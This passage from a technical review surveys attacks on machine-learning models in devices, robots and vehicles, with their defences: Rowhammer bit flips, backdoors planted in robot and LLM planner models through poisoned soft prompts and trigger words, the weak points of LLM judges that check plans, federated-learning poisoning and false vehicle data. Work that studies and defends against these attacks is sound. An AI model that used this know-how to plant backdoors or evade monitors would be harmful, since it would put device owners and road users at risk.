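They also ran the whole attack on a desktop PC with up-to-date software and memory that has built-in protection against Rowhammer. The attacking program had ordinary user rights on the same machine and never read the model file. With 16 prepared blocks of memory, the median attack reduced the accuracy of all four language models to 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, the same as guessing. A model that recognises spoken commands, small enough for a cheap device at 22,600 parameters, fell from 92% to 9.9%. The image classifier ResNet50 held up best, but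 still fell from 96.1% to 21.6%. The smallest models were harder to attack because their biases take up little memory. With only four prepared blocks, fewer than half of the attempts on the speech model flipped a bit in its biases.

This Rowhammer attack requires a program running on the same machine, which rules out many devices. An attacker may be able to run one on a shared server or a hub that runs other companies' apps, but not on a door lock that runs only its maker's software, unless they have already broken in. The attack also can't alter biases stored in a specialised chip's internal memory.

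The attack doesn't spread easily across a fleet either. *ROBBIN* explains that every memory chip has its own pattern of weak cells, so the attacker has to search and hammer each device separately. By contrast, if ten thousand hubs share a model on one central server, a handful of bit flips there gives all of them a faulty model at once. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) points out that corrupted weights affect every later answer.

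Reducing a model to chance accuracy is also a crude attack, because it is easy to notice. If a hub misunderstands nearly every command, its owner will soon restart it, which loads clean weights. A burglar would rather have a model that fails once and otherwise works normally.

### Defences against altered weights

Abumandour and colleagues tested CoarseHammer against two existing defences. The first, Ranger, limits the values in each layer to the range they take in normal use. It did not change the attack's success rate, because quantized models already clip their values to about the same range, and a flipped bias keeps them at the limit of that range. The second defence, which sets tighter limits on each part of a layer, reduced the success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the rate stayed at 96.8% or higher on the other five models.

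DeepDyve runs a smaller second model next to the main one and repeats the main calculation whenever the two disagree. After 20 flips in each model, it flagged more than 96% of inputs, but the repeat used the same damaged weights, so it couldn't restore the right answer. Frequent alarms might be enough protection for a lock that can safely stay shut, but a car in traffic needs a correct answer or at least a safe way to stop.

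Other defences try to stop attackers from choosing which bits they flip. Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, add random dummy operations that shift data in memory, so that an aimed flip lands somewhere random. They justify this with evidence that random flips rarely matter. That holds for flips spread over a whole model, but CoarseHammer succeeds with random flips inside a few small tensors. Abumandour and colleagues raise this objection but have not tested CoarseHammer against ObfusBFA. They also list defences that should stop any Rowhammer attack by one program on another by keeping each program's data physically separate in memory. One of these uses 7.2% more memory on average.

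Detection may be more practical than prevention where a device can fall back on a safe state. Rahaman and colleagues designed counters for AI chips to record statistics on each layer's outputs, such as the share of zeros. A small classifier on the chip compares these statistics with the pattern of a clean model. This monitor detected up to 98% of attacks on vision models and between 74% and 95% on language models. In the chip design, it added less than 3% to energy use and less than 4% to area, and slowed the model by about 10%, or 6% in a lighter setting. The slowdown is similar to that of older methods. Yan and colleagues report that DeepDyve needs 9.1% more computation, and that NeuroPots, which plants decoy weights for attackers to hit, takes 9.7% more time. The new monitor could also repair vision models almost completely, and language models partly. But it needs a new chip, so it can't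 protect devices already in people's homes.

A checksum hidden in the weights can also detect changes. *SANAI* (2026) tested two versions, each with 70,192 injected faults. One reads the weight bits directly and catches every flip. The other works from rounded values and misses most flips in the low bits, which do little harm. But it also misses flips of the sign bit, because they change an eight-bit weight by exactly 128, which leaves the checksum unchanged. This version would therefore miss the hub's weight changing from −2 to 126.

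Some attackers can edit the stored model file instead of hammering memory. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, tried this with a small model that helps choose what an iPhone suggests to its user. They used a virtual iPhone whose built-in restrictions they had removed. Overwriting 16 bytes of the model's weight file changed its answer on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. They found no check on the weights when the phone used them. The main barrier is that Apple signs and seals the part of storage that holds these files, and a restart restored the original. An attacker therefore has to defeat the seal first, and also control the start-up process to make the change last.

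### Backdoors in models that control robots

A backdoor leaves a model working normally until a trigger appears. In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted one by flipping only 68 bits. They attacked two models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements of a robot arm, and used a red mug in the camera's view as the trigger. Sixty of the flips adjusted the weights that produce one internal value, so that it became large when the mug was visible and stayed near zero otherwise. The other eight changed a single later weight so that a large value disturbed the arm's movements.

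The tests were closed-loop but simulated. With the mug in view, the first model's success rate on one set of tasks fell from 97.2% before the attack to 9.9% afterwards. With no added objects in view, it was 97.6% before and 98.0% after. Over both models and four sets of tasks, success without the trigger never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points. Mugs of most other colours had little effect, though an orange one sometimes set off the backdoor. For comparison, 68 random flips made the robot fail every task with or without the mug, which any owner would notice.

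This attack makes the robot fail, but the attacker can't choose what the robot does instead. The attacker also needs white-box knowledge of the model and must flip specific bits. Abumandour and colleagues calculate that, on the most resistant memory they modelled, the chance of flipping even 28 specific bits with Rowhammer is about 2 in 10¹¹³. An attacker who can edit the model file avoids that difficulty.

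*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), which a Binghamton University team presented at a robotics conference in 2026, describes a backdoor that makes a robot carry out a harmful action of the attacker's choice. The attack targets planners, language models that turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps. In the arrangement studied, one general language model runs on a central server, and each robot adds its own *soft prompt*, a small set of trained numbers that adapts the model to a kitchen or a warehouse. The attacker puts the backdoor into the soft prompt, either through poisoned training data or by doing the training, without touching the server. In most of the experiments, a tenth of the training examples contained a trigger word and a harmful plan.

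Across seven language models, the planner produced all the harmful steps in 97.3% to 100% of cases with a trigger word. Without a trigger word, accuracy was 99.4% to 100%. In a household simulator, the five models tested completed about as many ordinary tasks on average as versions without the backdoor, so routine testing would probably not reveal it.

The team also found that trigger words chosen by an optimisation program worked better than words picked by hand, the method used in earlier work. Of ten hand-picked triggers, the least reliable worked 86.7% of the time, and ordinary words set off the backdoor in up to 71.6% of cases. The optimised triggers worked at least 97.5% of the time, and ordinary words set off the backdoor in at most 2.5% of cases. Having several triggers lets an attacker avoid repeating one suspicious word.

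In one demonstration, a real robot arm received the instruction "serve apple herical", in which "herical" was the trigger. Press accounts, including Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* and one in Popular Science, give the trigger as "CF". The robot put the apple on a cutting board and picked up a toy knife, but its plan ended with cutting a toy hand instead of the apple. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but not how often it would succeed, because the published success rates count plans rather than completed movements.

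Someone also has to get the trigger word into the robot's instructions. The supply chain is more worrying for a fleet, since robotics companies may use models that a third party has trained, as Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, told Gadget. Inspecting the central model would not reveal the backdoor, because it is in the soft prompt.

### A second model that checks the plan

*PROTEA*, by the same team (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), describes a defence in which another language model judges a plan one step at a time. The system first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then updates the description after each step. This is meant to catch harm that builds up over several harmless-looking actions. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is fine unless the robot put someone's medicine in it a few steps earlier.

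They tested this with six language models as judges, on household plans into which they had inserted harmful behaviour such as pouring detergent into a coffee maker. These were not plans that MuTRAP had produced. *Recall* is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that were justified. For three of the judges, checking step by step was worse than simply reading the whole plan at once:

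| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, step by step | Recall, whole plan | Recall, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

These judges caught about as many harmful plans as before but raised more false alarms. They flagged wasteful actions, such as throwing out clean towels, and innocent ones, such as walking towards a bin. With Grok-3-mini, nearly a third of the alarms were false. The other three judges had missed many harmful plans when they read the whole plan (recall was between 50.7% and 78.7%), and checking step by step helped them considerably.

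All six judges date from 2025 or earlier, and a newer model may well do better. A judge would probably catch the plan from the MuTRAP demonstration, since "cut hand" appears as a separate step, but a careful attacker would choose something less obvious. The defence also depends on the judge being trustworthy. If the judge came from the same supplier as the planner, it might contain the same backdoor.

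### One copied model exposes the others

An attacker can develop a white-box attack on a victim's hub by buying the same product and reading out its model. For instance, the motion threshold of two thirds that opens the example home's door is the same in every house with that version of the model. The attacker can also practise at home, where nobody else will notice failed attempts, and then use the result elsewhere.

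Extracting a model from a device is often easy, at least on phones. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues in which 41% of apps with machine-learning models left them unprotected. Models could still be extracted from 66% of the apps that did use protection, so about four in five apps overall were open to copying. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. It also reports that an automated tool, DeMistify, reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. More elaborate methods, which read models from memory or infer them from side effects such as timing, often failed outside the laboratory.

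Operating systems contain models too. In 2026, Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model files from Apple devices and system software and found readable, unencrypted weights in 368 of them. That count is an upper estimate because their test for readable weights was loose. Nobody has published comparable figures for locks, hubs or heating controllers, and the phone figures may not apply to them.

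The Apple study also shows that an attack that works on one copy of a model works on every identical copy. All 22 iPad model files in one format were byte-for-byte identical to the iPhone versions. One model the researchers tested sorts text messages into advertising and ordinary messages. Inserting invisible characters between the letters changed its classification of 13 of 20 test messages, and the copies from the iPhone, the iPad and the test device gave identical outputs.

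### Making the copies differ

A manufacturer could respond by giving each device a slightly different model. Suppose a second hub uses the weights 3, 4 and −2.3. Without a phone present, it opens the door only if the motion reading is above about 0.77, so the burglar who pushes the reading to 0.70 gets into the first house but not the second. A burglar who can push it to 0.80 gets into both. The different weights also lock out a resident without a phone who produces a reading of 0.70.

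Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, tested this idea on image classifiers. Their method, VeilNN, gives each device its own version of the model. It adds groups of artificial neurons whose effects cancel out, splits and merges layers, and then alters the weights slightly. They then built adversarial examples on one version and tried them on the others.

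On average, 49% of these attacks failed, with little difference between the five attack methods. The paper calls this a 49% reduction in attack success, but the figure is strictly the share of attacks that failed. As in the hub example, stronger changes to the image weakened the defence. In one comparison, they reduced the share of attacks that failed from 57% to 35%. The varied models lost about 3.3% of their accuracy on ordinary images.

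The alternative defenses all stopped fewer than half of the attacks. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered inputs, stopped none in this setting because the attacker could tailor each input to the trained model. Adding randomness to the model stopped at most 5%, and less than 1% when the attacker could try ten times. Retraining a separate model for each device stopped between 30% and 44%, but training thousands of models is expensive.

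VeilNN depends on the manufacturer keeping the original model secret. An attacker who had the original succeeded against the varied copies 80% of the time, compared with 46% for an attacker who had only one of the copies. A company that has already sold devices containing the original can't make it secret again. Varying the copies also gives no protection if a backdoor in the original survives the changes, a case the experiments didn't cover.

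### From a wrong output to another machine

Most of these experiments tested nothing beyond the model's output. Agyemang and colleagues changed the predictions of two models that supply suggestions on a phone, but didn't observe the phone's own software acting on a changed prediction. Zhang and colleagues counted misread images without using a camera or a second device. The Binghamton robot did act on its plan, but it worked alone.

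In a device network, the same loss of accuracy could have quite different results. If a hub's speech model has become no more accurate than chance, the hub might open a lock at random. The lock might also stay shut if the hub's software ignores commands recognized with low confidence, or if the lock requires a PIN. The accuracy figures don't show which would happen, because the outcome depends on what the devices check before they act.

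## Experiments on models trained jointly by many devices

An attacker who flips bits or edits a model file has to reach every device, or a server that many of them use. In federated learning, controlling a few devices may be enough, because training spreads their influence to all the others. Companies already use federated learning at scale. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google uses it to improve next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard and Apple uses it to improve speech recognition in Siri.

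### How one update reaches every device

Training runs in rounds. The server picks some of the devices and sends them the current shared model. Each device trains its copy on its own data, such as a week of motion readings, and works out how much each weight has changed. It sends these changes, called an *update*, back to the server. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model:

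new weight = old weight + Σ (nₖ / n) × uₖ

Here uₖ is device k's change to the weight, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total number of examples on the devices chosen for that round. The server repeats this for every weight, then starts the next round with the new model.

The devices never contact each other, but each update changes the model that all of them receive. The bad data therefore spreads through normal messages, as a form of contagion. Every device ends up with the same flaw, so they can all fail together later. Disconnecting the attacker's device doesn't remove what it has already added to the shared model, although further training without malicious updates may weaken it.

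The averaging formula gives more weight to devices with more data, and the server usually has to rely on the amount each device reports. *Undermining Federated Learning Accuracy in EdgeIoT via Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the attacker's weight depends on the number of examples it reports. If nine honest devices have 100 examples each and the attacker claims 900, the attacker's update gets half the total weight.

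Some systems have no server, and each device combines its model with those of its neighbours. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) simulated an attacker replacing correct labels with wrong ones in the training data of vehicles that train this way. The errors spread from neighbour to neighbour over several hops. Flipping every label on 70 vehicles reduced average accuracy to 53%, about the same as guessing. However, the attack targeted the vehicles with the most accurate models, and a real attacker may not know which those are.

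### The mean, the median and robust aggregation

Suppose ten devices train a model that consists of a single number. Nine honest devices send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and the attacker's device sends 101. If all ten have the same amount of data, the mean is (9 + 101) / 10 = 11, far from anything the honest devices sent. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth values in order of size, is still 1.

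A rule that limits the influence of unusual updates is called *robust aggregation*. The median is one such rule, and there are several others:

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all ten values | 11 |
| Median | Takes the middle of the ordered values | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, then averages the rest | 1.025 |
| Norm-bounding, with a limit of 2 | Shrinks any update larger than 2 down to 2, then averages | 1.1 |

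In a real model, the median and trimmed mean work on each weight separately, while norm-bounding limits the size of the whole update.

An attacker who sends 1.2 instead of 101 looks like an honest device and barely moves the result in one round, but may be able to repeat this over many rounds. Hiding is also easier when honest devices send very different updates. Suppose the homes have very different routines and their nine updates are the whole numbers from −3 to 5. The mean and median are still 1, but an attacker who sends 5 now raises the median to 1.5, and no rule could tell that 5 from the honest one. Dang and colleagues point out that many robust rules assume honest updates lie close together. When they don't, these rules may also discard honest updates from unusual homes.

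### Lower accuracy or one planted error

*Untargeted poisoning* makes a model worse at everything, while *targeted poisoning* makes it misclassify particular inputs. Suppose a model recognises 50 kinds of road sign, equally common in the test data. If poisoning makes it misread every stop sign as a speed limit, its overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points. A backdoor that only a certain sticker triggers wouldn't lower accuracy at all.

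This is why *CARVY-FL* (2026) treats backdoors as the more serious threat. It also describes *model replacement*, in which the attacker enlarges an update to overcome the averaging. In the ten-device example, an attacker who wants the mean to be 5 can send 41, since (9 + 41) / 10 = 5.

Tests have to measure targeted errors separately. In *SecureDyn-FL* (2026), 20 simulated participants trained a model on network traffic from household devices, and the attack was meant to make the model mistake one class of traffic for another. The evaluation therefore reported accuracy on the targeted classes as well as overall. These measures may not be enough for a model that predicts several steps ahead. *FedWM-Guard* (2026) describes a possible attack on cars that share a model for predicting road traffic. The poisoned model predicts the next moment normally, but in the longer forecasts that the car's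 planner relies on, an obstacle disappears or slows down incorrectly.

Mild untargeted poisoning can also go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that the model could have reached 85%.

### Imitating honest updates

Li and colleagues designed an untargeted attack that needs no training data. The attacker intercepts the updates that nearby honest devices send over the air and measures how similar they are. A neural network then alters this pattern of similarities and combines it with the contents of the honest updates to produce a malicious one. The malicious update is meant to do as much damage as possible while staying within a set distance of every honest update, so that a server looking for outliers would not reject it.

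One test of the attack used five honest devices and two malicious ones over 100 rounds. Accuracy kept swinging between 50% and 70% on a set of small photographs, and between 50% and 80% on pictures of clothing.

The set-up favoured the attacker. Two of the seven devices (29%) were malicious, and the attacker could read the others' updates, which encryption would normally prevent. The server also combined the updates using a weighted mean, so the attack did not have to get past a median or trimmed mean. The experiment shows that a harmful update can resemble those from honest devices, but it does not show how well the attack would work in a large fleet with a robust aggregation rule.

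### Models that never stop learning

Some models keep learning after they go into use. For example, a program that monitors a home network for intruders may update itself with each new traffic record to keep up with changes in devices and attacks. An attacker who can alter those records can affect the model immediately, because it isn't checked between training and use.

*Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tested five such learners on recorded traffic from connected devices. One attack flipped the labels of some training records. The other left the labels unchanged and added random noise to the measurements, up to 10% of each measurement's range.

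Flipped labels did more damage than noise. With 40% of labels flipped, the accuracy of one learner, Leveraging Bagging, fell from 89.8% to 19.1%. Two others stayed at exactly 94.2%, the score a model would get by giving every record the more common of the two labels. They may have learned nothing that poisoning could spoil, so their stable scores probably don't show robustness. Noise had less consistent effects, and one learner became more accurate at the 40% rate. Nwokoye and colleagues leave repeated runs and significance tests to future work, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

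They also tried a defence that adds an extra, deliberately attacked copy of each batch of training data. This is how it affected the accuracy of a learner called Streaming Random Patches:

| Labels flipped by the attacker | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 11.2% |
| 40% | 28.6% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 5.5% | 90.6% |

Nwokoye and colleagues highlight the 90.6% as the best result against flipped labels. But the defence ruined the model when there was no attack, and helped only when every label was wrong. This is probably because the defence itself flips labels, which adds errors to clean data but, with only two possible labels, restores the correct ones when an attacker has flipped them all. Users would therefore need to know that an attack was under way before applying the defence.

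Alarms were no more helpful. A *drift detector* warns when a model's errors change in a way that suggests the data has changed. In the run with the most alarms, one of the 24 coincided with a poisoned record. Chance alone would predict more matches, since 40% of the training records were poisoned, so the method of counting matches may be flawed. Even so, an operator couldn't rely on these alarms, because some learners set off 13 with no poisoning.

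### How many devices can an attacker control?

Experiments like these often give the attacker a large share of the devices or data. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that such results are weak evidence about real systems. Earlier attack papers assumed that up to 25% of devices were compromised. For Google's Gboard keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. Buying the phones would cost about $25 each, and an attacker who had broken into that many could make money more directly by stealing passwords. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit at 0.1% of devices if the attacker can only alter training data, and at 0.01% if the attacker controls the updates that devices send.

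At those levels, large fleets are protected by the way the server picks devices. If 0.01% are compromised and the server picks 50 per round, the chance that a round includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

or about one round in 200. In their experiments, norm-bounding and other robust rules kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point in most settings, even with 1% of devices compromised.

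Shejwalkar and colleagues also concluded that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but the evidence for this is weaker. Attackers who controlled 0.01% of devices still cut accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4% on a dataset of shopping records. Each figure is the highest accuracy reached in any round. The researchers acknowledge that one update of unlimited size can wreck a plain average, so the best round under attack may have come before the server first picked an attacker. They studied only untargeted poisoning, so their results don't show whether plain averaging resists backdoors.

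Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) note in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that an attacker doesn't have to break into real devices, because a laptop can run software that poses as many phones. They simulated 1,200 genuine devices and 240 fake ones that had no information about the genuine devices' data or the server's defence. Earlier attacks had often pushed a weight up in one round and down in the next, so the effects cancelled out. Xie and colleagues made the fake devices push each weight in the same direction throughout, and reduced the size of the push when it seemed not to be affecting the model. They tested the attack against nine aggregation methods, eight of them defences, on five datasets. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the final model performed close to random guessing or worse. On one image dataset, adding 5% fake devices defeated the median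 and most of the other defences.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, explain much of the disagreement by the different systems that each side has in mind. Houmansadr had also worked on the 2021 critique. Gboard and Siri have protections against fake participants, but smaller services built on other companies' software may not. The paper also proposes a mixed attack, in which the attacker breaks into a few real devices and uses their data to generate realistic data for many fake ones. It estimates the cost for hijacked cameras and routers at $1 per device, assuming that one in a hundred runs the targeted application. These are the results when 20% of participants were malicious and the server used the median:

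| Attacker's devices | Estimated cost | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 real and 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 real and 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 real | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Random guessing would score 10%. A single real device therefore made the cheap attack almost as damaging as one costing 80 times as much. The prices are assumed, and the attack works only if the server accepts hundreds of fake participants.

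An attacker might also take over the identity of a device that the server already trusts. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (2026) tested this on two groups of physical devices, one of ten Raspberry Pi computers and the other of eight Nvidia Jetson boards. The attack disconnected devices from the wireless network as a step towards impersonating them. It required a network that didn't use a standard protection for Wi-Fi control messages. Some development boards for connected devices don't fully support this protection.

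Later work has adopted some of the critics' conditions. *XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 devices, with 1% picked per round and attackers who didn't coordinate, but still let attackers control as much as 30% of the devices. The damage grew with their share. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors with 1% to 10% of participants malicious, random selection, and devices that differed in data, speed and connection. Attacks that had worked almost everywhere under ideal conditions became unreliable. Several still succeeded often on images and text, while most did poorly on a table of hospital records. One attack on shopping data worked only when ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice. These shares of malicious devices are still at least ten times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

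Chen and colleagues also listed 14 software platforms for federated learning, 11 of which offered no defence against poisoning. The critics' reassurance about simple defences applies only to companies that use them.

Fleet size also matters. In a fleet of ten thousand hubs, 0.1% is ten hubs, which an attacker could buy. In a factory with 200 connected machines, one compromised machine is 0.5%. The critics' case is strongest for untargeted attacks on very large services that verify their devices, and much weaker for a small manufacturer that accepts any device and takes a plain average of their updates.

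### What the devices would do

Nearly all of these experiments stop at measuring the model's accuracy on a dataset of images, shopping records or network traffic. Even the tests on physical boards examined only the training and the network used for it, not what a drone would do in flight with the resulting model.

An accuracy figure also doesn't show which inputs the model gets wrong. Suppose two poisoned versions of the hub's model are tested on 1,000 records, half of which come from empty houses, and each gets 100 wrong, for an accuracy of 90%. If one version made all its errors on occupied houses, it would turn down the heating while residents were home, whereas a version that made them all on empty houses would unlock the door in a fifth of the cases where nobody was home.

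An exception is *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which studies poisoning of jointly trained driving controllers and tests a defence in a closed-loop simulation of highway traffic.

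## Traffic simulations with false data from vehicles

Researchers usually use closed-loop traffic simulation to study how a driving model's errors affect traffic, because they can't safely provoke crashes among real cars. Most of the studies below use SUMO, which simulates individual vehicles moving through a road network, or CARLA, which also generates sensor data for each car.

Nearly all of these traffic simulations involve false data injection. Connected cars send their position, speed and heading by radio to each other and to roadside equipment, and some also send hazard warnings or lists of objects their sensors have detected. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) points out that it doesn't prove the contents are true. An attacker who owns a car with valid credentials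 can sign a false position as easily as a true one.

### How cars combine their views

A parked lorry may hide a cyclist from one car but not from another across the road. In *collaborative perception*, cars share sensor information so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. They can share raw sensor readings, which uses a lot of radio capacity, or lists of detected objects, which leaves out detail. Most research concerns a compromise called *intermediate fusion*, in which each car sends a *feature map*, a grid of numbers that a neural network has computed from its sensor readings.

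The receiving car then goes through five steps, 10 to 20 times a second:

1. Fusion combines the received feature maps with the car's own.
2. Detection turns the combined map into a box around each object, with a position and a size.
3. Tracking links the boxes from successive frames into a path for each object.
4. Prediction extends each path a few seconds into the future.
5. Planning decides whether to brake, steer or carry on.

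Only the first step uses data from other cars, but an error there can pass through all the others.

### A lane change that never happens

Earlier attacks on collaborative perception were designed to insert a nonexistent car or remove a real one. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) instead shifted the apparent position of a real car by at most 0.5 m in any frame. An error that small is harmless in a single frame, but over several frames it can look like movement.

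Suppose a car is keeping to its lane alongside the victim, 3.5 m to the left. The attacker's data shifts it towards the victim by 0.15 m in one frame, 0.30 m in the next and 0.45 m in the third. If frames are a tenth of a second apart, the car seems to be moving sideways at 1.5 m per second. Predicting the same movement for another two seconds adds 3 m, which puts the car almost directly in the victim's path, so the victim brakes even though the car isn't changing lanes.

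Real tracking software smooths out some of this false movement. In the experiments, shifts of up to 0.5 m produced a tracking error of about 1.4 m, and the predicted path was then typically wrong by 3 to 5 m.

The attacker controls one car in the group and alters only the data that car sends. The attacker changes the car's feature map to show the target at the false position and amplifies the map's values so that they outweigh those from the other cars. This is a white-box attack, which means the attacker needs access to the detection model's internals, but cars that share feature maps usually run the same model, so the attacker already has a copy. Even when the attacker's and victim's cars used different models with a common feature format, 87.5% of single-frame attacks put the target close to the intended position, compared with 73.3% when both used the same model.

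Zhang and colleagues first applied the attack to recorded traffic. They counted a case as dangerous if the target's predicted path came within 3 m of the victim, close enough to set off emergency braking. In 102 scenes from a simulated dataset, 19% to 50% of cases were dangerous, depending on the victim's software and what the attacker knew about it. The headline figure of "up to 50%" comes from this simulated sensor data. In 45 scenes recorded by real vehicles, only 7% to 11% of cases were dangerous.

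The researchers then ran the attack in a closed-loop test in CARLA. The victim braked without cause on 9 of 12 clear roads, and on average lost 52% of its speed within a second. In a second set of runs, a stopped car partly blocked the victim's lane, and the attacker made it appear to be out of the way. The victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs. In those runs, the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5, and in the worst case the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h with a tenth of a second left.

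The samples are small, so nine out of 12 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 43% and 95%. The victims in the false-braking runs were also driving at only about 22 km/h, so the results provide little evidence about motorways. The attack requires a suitable car close to the victim, which fits the state-machine model, where a wrong output matters only in certain situations.

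### Why consistency checks miss small shifts

Existing defences look for cars whose data conflicts with other cars' data. One of them, CAD, compares maps of which parts of the road are occupied and raises an alarm when the conflicting area exceeds about 2.7 square metres. This detects an invented car on an empty stretch of road but misses a real car shifted by half a metre, because the false outline still covers most of the true one.

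Another defence, LUCIA, compares whole feature maps and gives each car a trust score. The attack changes around 50 of a map's roughly 140,000 locations, so it barely affects the overall comparison. The attacker's average trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

Zhang and colleagues tested existing defences against the multi-frame attacks. When set to raise an alarm in 5% of harmless cases, the defences detected at most about 13% of the attacks. Random alarms at the same rate would detect 5%.

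The paper's own defence, PoseGuard, focuses on objects that could affect the car's next decision. If the car's own sensors and the combined data disagree about such an object, PoseGuard compares the feature maps only in the area around it, where the amplification that the attack relies on makes it detectable. At the same false-alarm rate, this comparison caught 58% to 84% of attacks in the simulated dataset and about half in the real recordings. It also detected the attack in all 22 CARLA runs.

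A 5% false-alarm rate is still high for a system that runs ten times a second. If PoseGuard checked one object in every frame, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. The earlier steps, which select the objects to check, should make false alarms much rarer, but the published rates cover only the final comparison. PoseGuard also doesn't determine what the car should do after an alarm. Ignoring all shared data would stop the attack, but the car would again be unable to detect the cyclist behind the lorry.

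### Turning trust scores against an honest car

Attackers can also exploit defences that lower a car's trust score when it disagrees with other cars. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which no car sends falsified data. The attacker places or tows an object whose shape makes it hard for laser sensors to detect from behind but easy from the side. A car behind the object reports an empty road, while cars to the side report an obstacle. The defence treats the car in the minority as the likely attacker and reduces its influence or excludes it.

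The attack's effect depended heavily on the defence. MATE, which updates trust scores over ten frames, wrongly marked down the targeted car in up to 87.8% of simulated sequences, compared with 12.9% when an ordinary car stood in the object's place. On data from real vehicles, it did so in 55.2% of sequences with the attack and 27.8% without it.

Losing one car's data did less damage than these rates suggest. Liu and colleagues measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a system misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The largest drop with an adversarial object in the scene was 6.0 points, with a different defence from the one that produced the 87.8%. Excluding the targeted car from every frame, without an adversarial object, lowered the score by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the model. But an average can hide a serious loss if the excluded car was the only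 one with a view of a particular pedestrian. The experiments didn't include driving, so they don't show how often the missing data would cause a crash.

The study found a trade-off between noticing small inconsistencies and attributing them correctly. ROBOSAC, which compares complete lists of detected objects, rarely excluded the honest car because one disputed object hardly changes the list. For the same reason, it would probably miss a single object invented by an attacker.

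The researchers propose that each car also run the defence on its own data and mark any doubtful area as uncertain. The other cars then leave that area out when they calculate trust. This reduced the attack's success rate by between 35% and 100%, and in MATE's worst case the rate fell from 87.8% to 28.6%. A malicious car could use the same mark to avoid a penalty, but the others would then ignore its data for that area too.

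### A defence that trusts no car

Many defences use the receiving car's own sensors as the standard of comparison. But an attacker can interfere with those as well, for example by shining a laser at them. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, therefore compare each frame with the one before it. Most objects on a road are still there a tenth of a second later, so a sudden change in the list suggests an attack. The comparison uses

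similarity = M / (A + B − M)

where A and B are the numbers of objects in the two frames and M is the number that match. If each frame has ten objects and nine match, the similarity is 9 / 11, or about 0.82. Ordinary driving gave values around 0.8, while the attacks in the study rarely left it above 0.3.

After an alarm, the method splits the cars into two groups and checks each group's combined data against the last good frame. Every car in a group that passes gets credit. Any group with a malicious car should fail, so malicious cars should never get credit. The share of checks that pass also indicates the number of malicious cars. With k malicious cars, a random group contains none about once in 2ᵏ tries, so if a quarter of the checks pass, there are probably two. Later groupings put the most suspicious cars together, which lets benign cars pass sooner.

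In tests with five cars, the defence needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame, while two older methods needed about 7. It also recovered 79% to 87% of the precision lost to three kinds of attack. One attack cut average precision from 80.7 to 17.0, and the defence restored it to 68.9. A car using only its own sensors scored 56.4, so with the defence in place, sharing data was still worthwhile when two cars in the group were malicious.

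Estimating the number of attackers takes longer in larger groups of cars. The estimate settled within about four frames for five cars, but took around 100 frames for 15 cars and up to 500 for 20. At ten frames a second, 500 frames is 50 seconds, a long time in traffic. The method also assumes that the first frame is correct.

Yu and colleagues tested attacks that drastically changed the scene. The half-metre shifts in the false lane change would probably not set off their alarm, because a slightly displaced car still matches its box in the previous frame. A slow drift might also become part of the reference for later frames.

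### False queues at traffic lights

Traffic lights can act on vehicle reports too. Conventional lights follow a timetable or respond to sensors in the road. A learned controller is a model trained by trial and error on simulated traffic, with a reward after each decision. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, used this reward:

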